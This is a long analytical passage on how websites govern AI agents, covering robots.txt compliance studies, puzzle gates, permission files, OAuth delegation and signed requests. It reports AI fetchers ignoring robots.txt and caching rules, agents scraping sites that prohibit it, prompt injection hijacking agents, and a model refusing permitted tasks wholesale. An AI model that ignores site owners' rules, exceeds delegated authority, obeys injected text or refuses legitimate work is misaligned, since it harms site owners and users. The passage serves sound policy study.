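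### Reasoning gates

The word puzzles that agents solved faster than people did in the study by Kumar and colleagues are "reasoning gates". They make work for the language model instead of the processor. A model produces text in small units called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket, and each one takes computing time and usually costs money.

Each puzzle hides a word, with one clue for each letter. For example, the clues might lead to *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, whose first letters spell "isles". Kumar and colleagues chose this format over the alternatives because a web search answers trivia, standard software solves many logic puzzles, and checking programming tasks means running a stranger's code on the server.

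The site prepares its puzzles in advance. A language model writes trial puzzles, and models of different strengths attempt them. A puzzle counts as hard only if none but the strongest models can solve it. The model that wrote the trial puzzles then uses these examples to write many more from randomly chosen words and subjects, while another model checks that each has a solution. When an agent arrives, the server only has to compare its answers with the stored words and admit it if enough are right.

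In the most favourable result, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve it, which the paper reports as a ratio of 9.2. The ratio averaged 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for others. For proof of work with k = 20, it is about a million.

At $2 per million tokens, solving one of the hardest puzzles with DeepSeek R1 would cost about 9 cents. That hardly matters to someone booking a flight, but scraping a million pages, with one puzzle per page, would cost $92,000. But the site would also have to pay almost $10,000 to generate a million new puzzles, and an attacker could use up its supply at almost no cost by requesting puzzles and not solving them. Reusing puzzles would save money but let scrapers share the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generating puzzles still costs more than they would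 like, and they expect large companies to supply them as a service.

Weaker models also need more tokens to get in. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, DeepSeek R1 solved 37% and OpenAI's o3 solved 61%, using similar numbers of tokens per attempt, so R1 would need more attempts. A small version of Google's Gemma solved only 4%, or 9% when given many solved examples. Someone running such a model on her own computer would rarely get through, while a large company's scraper could use a stronger one. The site could set easier puzzles, but the scraper would then need fewer tokens too.

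Kumar and colleagues also tested ten people and two agents. They tested each agent both on a web page and through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to online services.

| Visitor | Admitted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Person without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| Person with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Agent on a web page, o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
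| Agent on a web page, o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Agent through MCP, o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| Agent through MCP, o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

Kumar and colleagues count people's failures to solve the puzzles as a strength, because a scraper could not hire cheap workers to solve them. But ordinary visitors then need another way in, and the paper suggests having them log in or prove they have a trusted device. A scraper with enough fake accounts could also log in and avoid the puzzles.

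## robots.txt and other published access rules

robots.txt works only if a developer has programmed the visiting software to read the file and comply with it, unlike a rate limit, which the server enforces itself. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, when crawlers were becoming common and site owners wanted to admit the well-behaved ones and turn away the rest. It stayed informal until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three others. Compliance is still voluntary, and whether ignoring the file can count as unlawful circumvention is a separate legal question.

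### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler looks for the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. A railway might publish this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /tickets/
Allow: /tickets/prices/
```

The first two lines name OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers. The third closes the whole site to them, because every path on a site begins with a slash. The rules under the asterisk apply to all crawlers that the file does not name, which should stay out of addresses beginning with /tickets/, except those beginning with /tickets/prices/.

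The exception works because, when several rules match an address, the crawler follows the one with the longest path. /tickets/prices/leeds matches both the Disallow rule, whose path has 9 characters, and the Allow rule, whose path has 16, so the crawler may fetch the page. /tickets/buy matches only the Disallow rule, so the crawler should leave it alone. No rule matches /timetable, so the crawler may fetch that too. The order of the rules makes no difference, and if matching Allow and Disallow rules have paths of the same length, the crawler follows the Allow rule.

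A crawler that finds a group under its own name ignores the general group, so site owners can unintentionally open pages that the general group closes. If the railway added a group for ChatGPT-User that closed only /drafts/, it would also open /tickets/ to ChatGPT-User. Programmers make mistakes with the format too. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) estimated that another research team's software had misread about one file in ten. That team has since fixed the error.

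### What the format leaves out

Each robots.txt rule specifies an agent's name and a path. A railway can disallow the page where it sells tickets, but it cannot let an agent read that page while forbidding it to press "Pay". It also cannot allow an agent working for a passenger and refuse the same agent when it works for a ticket tout.

The robots.txt format has no field for purpose either, so site owners have to express purposes through crawler names. This fails when one crawler serves several purposes, as Googlebot does. A site that blocked Googlebot to avoid AI training would also disappear from Google's search results. Google and Apple created the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which no crawler uses to identify itself, to solve this problem. As Liu and colleagues explain, a site owner who disallows one of these names opts out of that company's AI training but stays in its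 search index. This option is available only from companies that have chosen to offer it.

Some site owners add a line such as "Crawl-delay: 30" to robots.txt to ask crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests. RFC 9309 does not include Crawl-delay, and not every crawler supports it.

Agents that run in the user's own browser are harder to address in robots.txt because they usually send the same user-agent string as Chrome. The only rules that could apply to them are those under `User-agent: *`, which are for crawlers, and developers and site owners disagree about whether software acting for one person is a crawler.

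### Visits made at a user's request

OpenAI's documentation tells site owners that they can use robots.txt to keep out GPTBot, but that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates those visits. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, an earlier version of the page applied the file to ChatGPT-User as well. Perplexity likewise says that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it, as Search Engine Journal reports. Those three appear to be Anthropic's two crawlers and Claude-User, so the promise would not cover Claude-Agent, its browsing agent. xAI, which makes Grok, does not take a position in its documentation.

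The standard partly supports OpenAI's reasoning. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. Browsers have never consulted robots.txt, and it seems odd that a person may open a page herself but her software may not open it for her.

But Chen and colleagues also found that these fetchers do more than a browser does. The researchers asked AI services questions about pages on their own test sites and watched the server logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept the pages they fetched for one customer and used the copies to answer other customers' questions, so those customers' requests never reached the site. OpenAI's system did this for about 30 minutes.

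Site owners can also use a Cache-Control header to specify how long a recipient may reuse a copy of a page, or that it must not store one at all. OpenAI and xAI reused pages the same way regardless of the header. Anthropic ignored it until mid-October 2026, then began refetching pages marked "no-store" for each question, but still reused pages marked "private". Chen and colleagues also tested the Retry-After header, and none of the three services waited the specified ten seconds and then tried again.

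Site owners can also object on commercial grounds. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) argues that platforms are losing "experiential control", the power to decide what visitors see, and in what order, before they buy. She cites Pew Research Center's finding that people click on 8% of Google results pages that carry an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. Her strongest example is Tailwind CSS, a free tool for styling web pages whose makers sell related products. Visits to its documentation fell by 40% from early 2023, revenue fell by 80%, and the company laid off three-quarters of its engineers, even though the tool was more popular than ever.

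The Tailwind case shows what lost visits can cost, but obeying robots.txt would not have prevented much of the damage, because coding assistants had learned to write Tailwind code directly and programmers had less reason to open the documentation. The commercial argument is also too broad, since a person who uses an ad blocker or skips the home page escapes the site's control in the same way. The stored copies are a better reason to treat fetchers differently from browsers. They weaken OpenAI's argument for ChatGPT-User, but this reason does not apply to an agent that opens a page in its user's browser and keeps nothing for anyone else.

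### Who obeys the file

The best evidence on compliance with robots.txt concerns crawlers. Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers and fetchers visited unprompted. Seven complied, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but did not comply, and ChatGPT-User made one unexplained visit without fetching it.

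In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual robots.txt file on one busy site at their university with three stricter versions, each for two weeks. One specified a 30-second delay between requests, one barred bots from everything except a single folder, and one barred them from the whole site. Both bans exempted eight search-related bots. The researchers then calculated what share of each bot's behaviour complied with the rules.

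| Name given by the bot | 30-second delay | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| HeadlessChrome | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |

Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the ban on all but one folder and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, but part of this drop comes from how they scored each rule. A bot that opened one page and left counted as fully compliant with the delay, because there was no second request to measure, but the same visit broke the full ban. OpenAI's two bots also do not fit the pattern, since they obeyed the full ban and mostly ignored the partial one. They may have mishandled the exception for the open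 folder, which ClaudeBot followed without error.

The table lists bots by the names they reported, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some visitors had used other bots' names. HeadlessChrome is the default name of a Chrome browser running without a screen. Scrapers often use such browsers and AI agents sometimes do, so some of the visitors behind its low scores may be agents, but nobody can tell how many.

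A retrieval fetcher's treatment of robots.txt can change within two years. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open sites that were closed to them in robots.txt. Both requested the file first and then stayed out. In Kim and colleagues' experiment a few months later, ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt when under a full ban. But in tests that Chen and colleagues ran between September and November 2026, ChatGPT-User never requested the file. These results are consistent with a change that OpenAI had made to its written policy in the meantime.

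Chen and colleagues found that Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Their test sites allowed every crawler to visit every page, so this shows that Claude-User reads the file, but not that it would obey a ban. They also conclude that neither OpenAI nor xAI honours the file. This is reasonable for OpenAI, whose own policy supports it, but the evidence on xAI is inconclusive. xAI's fetcher identified itself as ordinary browsers and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks, so the researchers could not have recognised a robots.txt request from it.

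Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files, though some of those visits may have come from other software using its name. Few European sites have tried to keep out the newer fetchers. Only 9% disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

Smaller developers seem to comply least. Liu and colleagues tested 23 fetchers that companies other than OpenAI run for apps inside ChatGPT. One read robots.txt and obeyed it, another tried to read it but had a bug, a third usually skipped it, and the remaining 20 never requested it. A site owner who negotiates with OpenAI about ChatGPT-User would still have to deal with these fetchers.

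The main evidence on whether AI agents follow these rules comes from *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), which tested six models on 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. Each model had a tool for fetching web pages and was told to "scrape the landing page" of each site. An agent complied if it fetched no ordinary page from the site. With no further instruction, five of the six models almost never complied, and Grok 4.20 complied on 11% of sites. When the prompt told the agents to obey robots.txt and the site's terms, Claude Opus 4.6 complied on 40% of sites and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27%. When the prompt included the full text of both documents, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini each complied on more than 70% of sites.

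These figures are weaker evidence about robots.txt than they seem. Imperial and colleagues counted a site as prohibiting scraping if either its terms or its robots.txt did so, and on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites only the terms prohibited it. An agent that obeyed every robots.txt file but never read the terms would have scored 37%, close to Claude's result. They also counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if it named any AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot, even though an agent fetching one page for a user is not ClaudeBot. The word "scrape" in the prompt may also have changed how the models behaved. When the prompt added an instruction to ignore the site's rules, Claude refused on nearly every site, including 98.5% of those with no prohibition.

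The 180 people who took a comparable test complied about as often as the agents, but they refused permitted tasks much more often. Most of these models did not look for rules unless the user raised the subject, which is the more useful finding for a site owner. A developer could fix this by having the agent's software check robots.txt before each fetch, rather than leaving the decision to the model.

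None of these studies followed a user-directed agent as it clicked through a site in a browser. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready online shops are for agents, notes that the research it reviews measures declared policies, crawler compliance, or how easily sites can detect agents.

### Stating a purpose

The IETF is trying to add the field for purpose that robots.txt lacks. In January 2025 it set up its AI Preferences working group to give site owners a standard way to state how AI developers may use their content (IETF, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, 2025). The group is writing a shared vocabulary of uses and a method for attaching a preference to a page or a site. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* describes the plan as an extension of RFC 9309. A railway could then let any crawler fetch its timetable and ask all of them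 not to train on it, without knowing each crawler's name.

Unlike an ordinary robots.txt rule, such a preference still matters after the crawler has left. A company may fetch a page once and use the copy for search, for training and for answering questions months later. A workshop report from the IETF (2026) therefore discusses a crawler's collection of a page separately from a model's use of that page to produce an answer. The site owner can find the crawler's visit in a server log but usually cannot see how the copy is used.

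The IETF's AI Preferences group has struggled to agree on which uses its vocabulary should list. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a dispute over a broad category for AI use, which would have covered a model's use of a page after training. The group's chairs responded by narrowing the scope of the first standard so that it could be finished. The vocabulary was still a draft in September 2026, when *terms.txt* (2026), a separate proposal that combines consent with payment, cited version 07.

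The broad opt-out category matters most for user-directed agents. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa objects that a site owner who opts out under a broad definition may also block summaries, translations and assistants that people rely on. A narrow vocabulary avoids that harm, but leaves site owners with no standard way to object to fetches made for users.

Any new vocabulary will also be useful only if site owners can publish it. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although almost all wanted some way to block AI crawlers. The researchers also found that, of 1,182 artists' websites, more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow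 AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists using it had turned on. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence that a site's owner welcomes AI visitors. An earlier signal, the "noai" tag placed in a page's code, appeared on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

### Stating which actions an agent may take

AI preferences concern what happens to content. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file for rules about what an agent does on the page. They call it agent-permissions.json, and agents would look for it at a standard address, as crawlers do with robots.txt. Their example is a travel assistant that may check seat availability but may not pay for a booking without a person's approval. In their format, a railway could write that rule like this:

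```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#pay",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 4, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The verb names the action, and the selector identifies the button in the page's code. An agent may press "Pay" if a person confirms it first, and no more than four times an hour. Other verbs cover reading content, following links, submitting forms and playing media, so the railway could let agents read a form but not submit it.

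The file has a list of guidelines in ordinary language for rules that do not apply to any one button. A site might require agents to add "_bot" to the name of any account they create, or forbid them to send direct messages to anyone except its administrators. The file can also point agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues consider almost always better than clicking through pages. Another proposed file, llms.txt, helps language models find and read a site's content but sets no limits on behaviour.

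Rules about buttons can be enforced by software, unlike robots.txt in the ScrapeBench test. Marro and colleagues built a library that lets an agent's browser controls check the file before each click. If a rule forbids the click, the browser doesn't carry it out, whatever the model has decided. The file's guidelines, however, work only if the model reads and follows them. They also give a hostile site another place to hide instructions meant to take over the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted text.

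The rate limits run into the counting problem from the previous section, because an agent can count its own actions but not those of other agents. If a site allows ten posts an hour and a thousand agents obey, it may still receive 10,000 posts an hour. The site would also need its own limit and a way to tell the agents apart.

Adoption is the larger problem, since nothing in the file forces agents to comply. Marro and colleagues expect agent developers to support it because their agents would then meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. Agents get that benefit only if many sites publish the file and treat compliant agents better, but sites have little reason to do so until many agents comply. Search engines and site owners overcame a similar problem with robots.txt because both gained from orderly crawling. Shops and booking sites may gain from orderly agents in the same way, though Marro and colleagues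 accept that sites funded by advertising probably would not.

### Could published preferences close the open web?

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to the IETF's work on preferences. The EFF argues that automated access to public pages supports journalism, security research, the Internet Archive, price comparison and tools for disabled people. In its view, the proposals would turn neutral technical standards into a means of charging for access and give site owners a veto over these uses. It also objects to Web Bot Auth, an IETF project for signed requests, because sites could use the signatures to admit only approved bots and refuse competitors, dissidents or anyone who had not paid.

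The two proposals carry different risks. A site can enforce signed requests because its server can turn away any bot without an approved signature. A preference in robots.txt blocks nothing by itself, so a researcher or archivist can ignore it, as many bots already do. EFF's stronger point is that preferences could become legally binding in some countries. Liu and colleagues report that a draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act required companies that signed it to obey robots.txt. If lawmakers extended such a duty to a broad category of AI use, a site owner could forbid a blind customer's agent from reading a page that the customer herself is free to open.

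Publishers can answer that refusing them a standard signal will not keep their sites open. EFF itself accepts that bots can take a site offline and that AI may undermine publishers' income. Srinivasan argues that platforms that cannot tell good-faith agents from bad ones will add more paywalls and logins, which also shut out archivists and researchers. Marro and colleagues similarly argue that a site that cannot state which actions it allows tends to block all agents. Many who want such signals are not large companies. The artists in Liu and colleagues' survey most often said that they wanted to protect their work, had not agreed to the crawling and received no payment for it.

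This answer is persuasive for bulk collection, where the artists' complaint applies directly and a preference against training would not affect readers' own tools. It is weaker for visits made at a user's request. Srinivasan herself warns that a few identity providers could form a cartel if only the agents they approve can use the web, and she wants exemptions for small developers. A vocabulary limited to training would avoid most of EFF's objection, but it would also leave OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic to decide whether a site's rules apply when a user has asked for the page.

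## Accounts, logins and delegated authority

Visitors can't get past a login page by ignoring it, as they can with robots.txt, because the server sends account pages only to someone with a valid session. The site attributes everything done in an account to the one person named on it, so that it can hold that person responsible. The reCAPTCHA v3 tests showed that a long-established account can also help a visitor pass as human.

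### Lending a login

A user can type her password into an agent, give it a copy of her session cookie, or let it work in a browser where she is already logged in. In each case the agent can do everything she can do with the account. She may only want to know when a parcel will arrive, but the agent could also change the delivery address, read her old orders and spend money on her saved card.

A site cannot use the login to tell a user's requests from her agent's, because both come from the same account. Hossen (2026) showed in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that an agent in a signed-in browser can even press the button that gives another company access to the user's account.

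A customer can tell her agent to check the delivery date and do nothing else, but the shop is never told of that limit and so cannot enforce it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn that such instructions are also unreliable as a security measure, since the model may misread them or follow text that an attacker has hidden in a page. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

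Extra login steps interrupt an agent without limiting what it can do once it has logged in. Many sites send a one-time code when someone logs in from a new device. An agent running on its developer's servers looks like a new device, so it has to stop and ask the user for the code. If the agent can read the user's email, it may be able to fetch an emailed code itself, but then the code no longer shows that the user is present.

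A passkey is harder to lend to an agent. It is a cryptographic key that the user's phone or computer normally uses only after she gives a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, so the agent needs her to log in. The site then sets an ordinary cookie, which an agent in that browser can use until it expires. The site can ask for the passkey again before a payment so that she approves the most important step, but then the agent cannot finish the purchase while she is asleep.

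An online shop might want to know which software is visiting, so that it could slow down a faulty program. It might also want to know whom the software acts for, so that it could refund the right customer, and what that customer has allowed, so that it could refuse an order over her spending limit. When an agent uses the customer's login, the shop learns only who she is, and the visit looks as if she were making it herself.

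### A $50 grant with OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets someone give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. If a shop accepts orders through an API, the process might go like this:

1. The agent's developer registers the agent with the shop.
2. The agent sends the user's browser to the shop's login page with a request for a scope, a short label for a kind of access, such as `orders:create`.
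3. The user logs in on the shop's own page, with a passkey if she has one, and the shop shows her what the agent wants.
4. If she approves, the shop sends the agent a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, a string that stands for her permission.
5. The agent attaches the token to each order, and the shop checks that the token is valid and covers that kind of action.

The agent never receives the user's password, and the user can cancel the agent's access without changing the password. The OAuth grant also keeps working after the user goes offline, which South and colleagues describe as a key requirement of OAuth's design.

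Now suppose she wants the agent to buy only from this shop, spend at most $50 and stop after one day.

| Limit | Can an ordinary scope express it? | What else the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place orders but not change the address | Yes, if the shop has separate scopes for them | Nothing |
| Buy only from this shop | Not reliably | A token that works only at this shop |
| Stop after one day | No | An expiry time of 86,400 seconds, with no automatic renewal beyond it |
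| Spend at most $50 in total | No | A stated limit and a running total |
| Buy something her sister will like | No | A person's judgement, or trust in the agent's |

OAuth has extensions for some of this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions resource indicators, which tie a token to a particular service, and Rich Authorization Requests, which replace a short label with structured details. The agent could use the second extension to ask for this:

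```
{
  "type": "shop_purchase",
  "locations": ["https://api.shop.example"],
  "actions": ["create_order"],
  "spending_limit": { "currency": "USD", "total": "50.00" }
}
```

The extension sets the general format, but the shop has to define what `shop_purchase` and `spending_limit` mean and write the code that enforces them. Another shop might use different names, so a developer would have to adapt the agent to each shop.

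The shop also has to track what the agent has spent, because two $30 orders are each under the $50 limit but together exceed it. If both orders arrive at the same moment, the shop must set aside $30 for the first before it checks the second. It must also decide whether delivery charges count toward the limit. If the user makes the same grant to ten shops, the agent can spend $500, because no shop sees the others' totals. Only her bank, or another service that handles all the payments, could enforce a single $50 limit across all ten shops.

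Even a perfect spending limit would let the agent buy $45 of printer ink instead of $45 of dog food. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the more general objection that a scope permits a kind of operation, and the server cannot distinguish the action the user wanted from any other the scope allows. The paper proposes authorising the particular operations a task requires. That would work well for "reorder the dog food", because the shop could restrict the grant to one product number. But a user who asks for a birthday present is relying on the agent to choose, so she cannot name the product in advance.

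*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a user who is present to consent and only one step of delegation. According to the paper, developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents end up replaying the user's own token or issuing broad, permanent keys. The point about consent is overstated, since the user has to be present only once. But the limit of one step causes problems when one agent passes part of a job to another.

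Suppose the shopping agent asks a second agent to spend $20 of the $50 on a card. If the shopping agent hands over its own token, the second agent can spend the full $50. *AIP* (2026) notes that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it, and discusses macaroons, which are tokens that the holder can restrict further. The shopping agent could add a $20 limit to a macaroon before passing it on, without contacting the shop. The shop would still need to keep a running total across all the tokens, because the agent could give three helpers a $20 token each, and together they could spend more than $50.

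Token exchange, an OAuth extension for swapping one token for another, has an optional field for the party acting on the user's behalf, so *AIP* overstates its limits in claiming that it keeps no record of the earlier delegation. According to *AI Identity*, there is still no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of delegation trace it back to the person who started it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a standard in which services would check the whole chain and permissions could never grow from one step to the next.

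The November 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* finds that the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, still offers only coarse scopes, while the finer controls come from research proposals. OAuth also helps only if the shop has an API for orders. An agent that clicks through the shop's ordinary pages uses the customer's cookie, and nobody asks her to approve a scope.

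### Authenticated delegation

An OAuth grant normally covers one program at one service. South and colleagues want any site to be able to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that that person has given it the necessary permissions. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another company (the OpenID provider), such as Google.

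The user logs in to her provider and registers the agent, or the agent's developer registers it in the background. The agent then carries three tokens:

- an ID token from the provider, which identifies the user, as in an ordinary login
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations
- a delegation token, which the user signs, stating what the agent may do and when the permission ends

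The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens. In the $50 example, the shop would verify all three, then check that the references match, that the permission has not expired or been withdrawn, and that the order is within the limit. A different agent could not use the delegation token with its own agent-ID token, because the reference would not match. In the doctor's case, the patient portal could learn from the agent-ID token that the agent cannot process video.

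Few people manage their own signing keys, so the provider or the agent's developer would probably hold the user's key. That company could then sign a delegation the user had never approved.

People also describe tasks in ordinary language, while a shop needs precise rules. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's instructions into structured permissions for the user to review. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write files about "projectAlpha" but not financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of allowed and forbidden directories. They accept that the user may miss a mistake in the translation, and that an attacker may get the model to write broader rules. Users may start approving requests unread if they get too many. South and colleagues therefore prefer to restrict which files, accounts and services the agent can reach, and to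 treat its ordinary-language instructions as guidance.

The proposal describes a design but does not show that it works at scale. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether such schemes would be effective or practical.

### Identifying one agent among many

The agent-ID token builds on earlier proposals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to an agent and to the user, developer and company behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to instances, each of which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, for example because an attacker has taken over one of them.

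Existing credentials aren't specific enough to distinguish one agent instance from another. An account identifies a user, but not which of that user's agents is acting. An API token usually identifies a user or device at a single service.

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that makes shopping and media recommendations, malfunctions and starts posting spam on discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's API token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If the agent presented the same ID everywhere, the forums could all report that ID to the company running the agent, and the company, if it responded, could stop that one session.

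The proposed ID has one part for the system and one for the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest linking the ID to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. If one instance created dozens of others to make scam calls, investigators could follow those links back to it. They might then identify the user from the company's records. A shop that saw only the ID would not learn who the user was or what she had allowed the agent to do.

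An ID is useful only if others can verify it. An attacker might alter a genuine ID, invent one, or attach one agent's ID to another. Encryption and digital signatures deal with most of these attacks, but users can still copy a conversation into a new session so that the two instances aren't linked. They can also run an agent themselves, with no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that move large sums or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs.

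### Signed requests

The scheme that companies have begun to use is narrower. Web Bot Auth, the IETF project that the Electronic Frontier Foundation has criticised, lets an organisation sign its software's web requests so that sites can recognise them. The organisation keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that the public key verifies. A shortened request might look like this:

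```
GET /timetable HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1790000000; expires=1790003600;
                 keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mV3d...:
```

The signature covers the railway's site name, the address agent.example, and the details on the `Signature-Input` lines, including an expiry time one hour after signing. The railway fetches the public keys from agent.example, unless it already has them, and picks the one that matches `keyid`. It then checks that the signature is valid and has not expired. If so, the railway can admit, block or rate-limit that address without relying on the user-agent string.

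Under the IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft leaves user identity and delegation out of its scope.

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers, although DataDome claims that it also ensures that nobody has altered the request. The signature in the example covers neither the page address nor the content of a form, so anyone who obtained it could attach it to a different request to the railway until it expired. They could pass as the agent, but would still need a customer's cookie or token to use her account. Meunier and Major recommend signing more of the request when this matters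 and setting signatures to expire within 24 hours.

Developers can sign an agent's requests most easily when the agent runs on their own servers, as OpenAI does for its cloud browser. Signing is hardest for agents that run as browser extensions, which also look most like ordinary customers. If a developer put its private key in every copy of an extension, someone could extract the key and sign anything with it. The developer's server could sign each request instead, but the developer would then learn which sites the user visits.

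By late 2026 several large companies had adopted signed requests, although the standard was unfinished. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* reports that the IETF working group adopted its first draft in September 2026. Cloudflare started a programme for signed agents in August 2025, according to tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem*. Early participants included ChatGPT agent, the payments company Block's agent Goose, and Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents. Amazon added signing to the browser in AgentCore, its service for running agents, so that agents could skip CAPTCHAs on participating sites. According to Srinivasan, Visa and Mastercard also sign agent traffic.

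*web-bot-auth* (Elimelech, 2026) lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel among the services that check signatures. Akamai and DataDome also offer checks. CHEQ, which also sells bot detection, reports that Shopify gives signed agents higher rate limits and that Google began using signatures to identify its bots and crawlers in June 2026. The claim about Google may be overstated, since Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test with some AI agents on Google's infrastructure.

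Most agents probably still do not sign their requests. DataDome (2026) reported in February that 80% of AI agents did not identify themselves by any reliable method. It also sent requests with a false ChatGPT-style user-agent string to about 700,000 sites, and 79.7% let them in. DataDome concludes that most sites cannot tell an impostor from a real agent, but the test does not show this, because many of those sites may admit everyone.

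### Which question each scheme answers

| Scheme | Which software is this? | Whom does it act for? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password or cookie | No answer | The account holder, who appears to be present | Anything the account allows |
| OAuth grant | The registered program | The account holder | The kinds of action in the scope, or finer limits that the service supports |
| Agent ID | The system and the particular session | Usually known only to the company running it | No answer |
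| Web Bot Auth | Software signed with a key from a known address | No answer | No answer |
| Authenticated delegation | The agent in the agent-ID token | The user in the ID token | Whatever the delegation token permits |

A shop could combine two of these schemes. The signature would show which organisation's software sent an order, and an OAuth token would show whose account it may use and for what. But a thief could attach a stolen token to a request signed for another agent, and both the token and the signature would still be valid. The shop would therefore have to check that it issued the token to the organisation that signed the request. Signing the part of the request that carries the token would also stop anyone from swapping the token afterwards.

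### Anonymity, gatekeepers and small developers

People can read much of the web anonymously, but they could lose that anonymity if their agents must identify themselves. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing requests reduces anonymity and advise against tying a key to one person. A signature from OpenAI shows only that one of its many users may be behind the request. But someone who runs her own agent and signs under her own web address can be recognised at every site the agent visits.

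Schemes that identify agents more fully also reveal more about their users. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider could track a user's agents across services. They suggest verifiable credentials as a more private option, because a user could prove one fact, such as her permission to spend $50, without disclosing the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that attackers could steal, or governments could demand, the records that connect agent IDs to users. Pattison and colleagues propose that where a person may browse anonymously, her agent should by default show only that someone has authorised it.

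Signed requests also give power to whoever decides which signers to trust. Under the IETF draft, anyone can publish a key and any server can check it, with no central registration. But a valid signature from an unknown address gives a site owner little information, so many will want a list of vetted signers. Critics of Cloudflare's programme, as tianpan.co recounts, objected that one company would control agents' access to a third of the web through its review queue. Galilee and colleagues answer that Cloudflare is only one option and site owners can choose their own identity providers. The protocol does allow this, but few small sites will vet signers themselves, and most will probably accept the list that comes with their bot protection.

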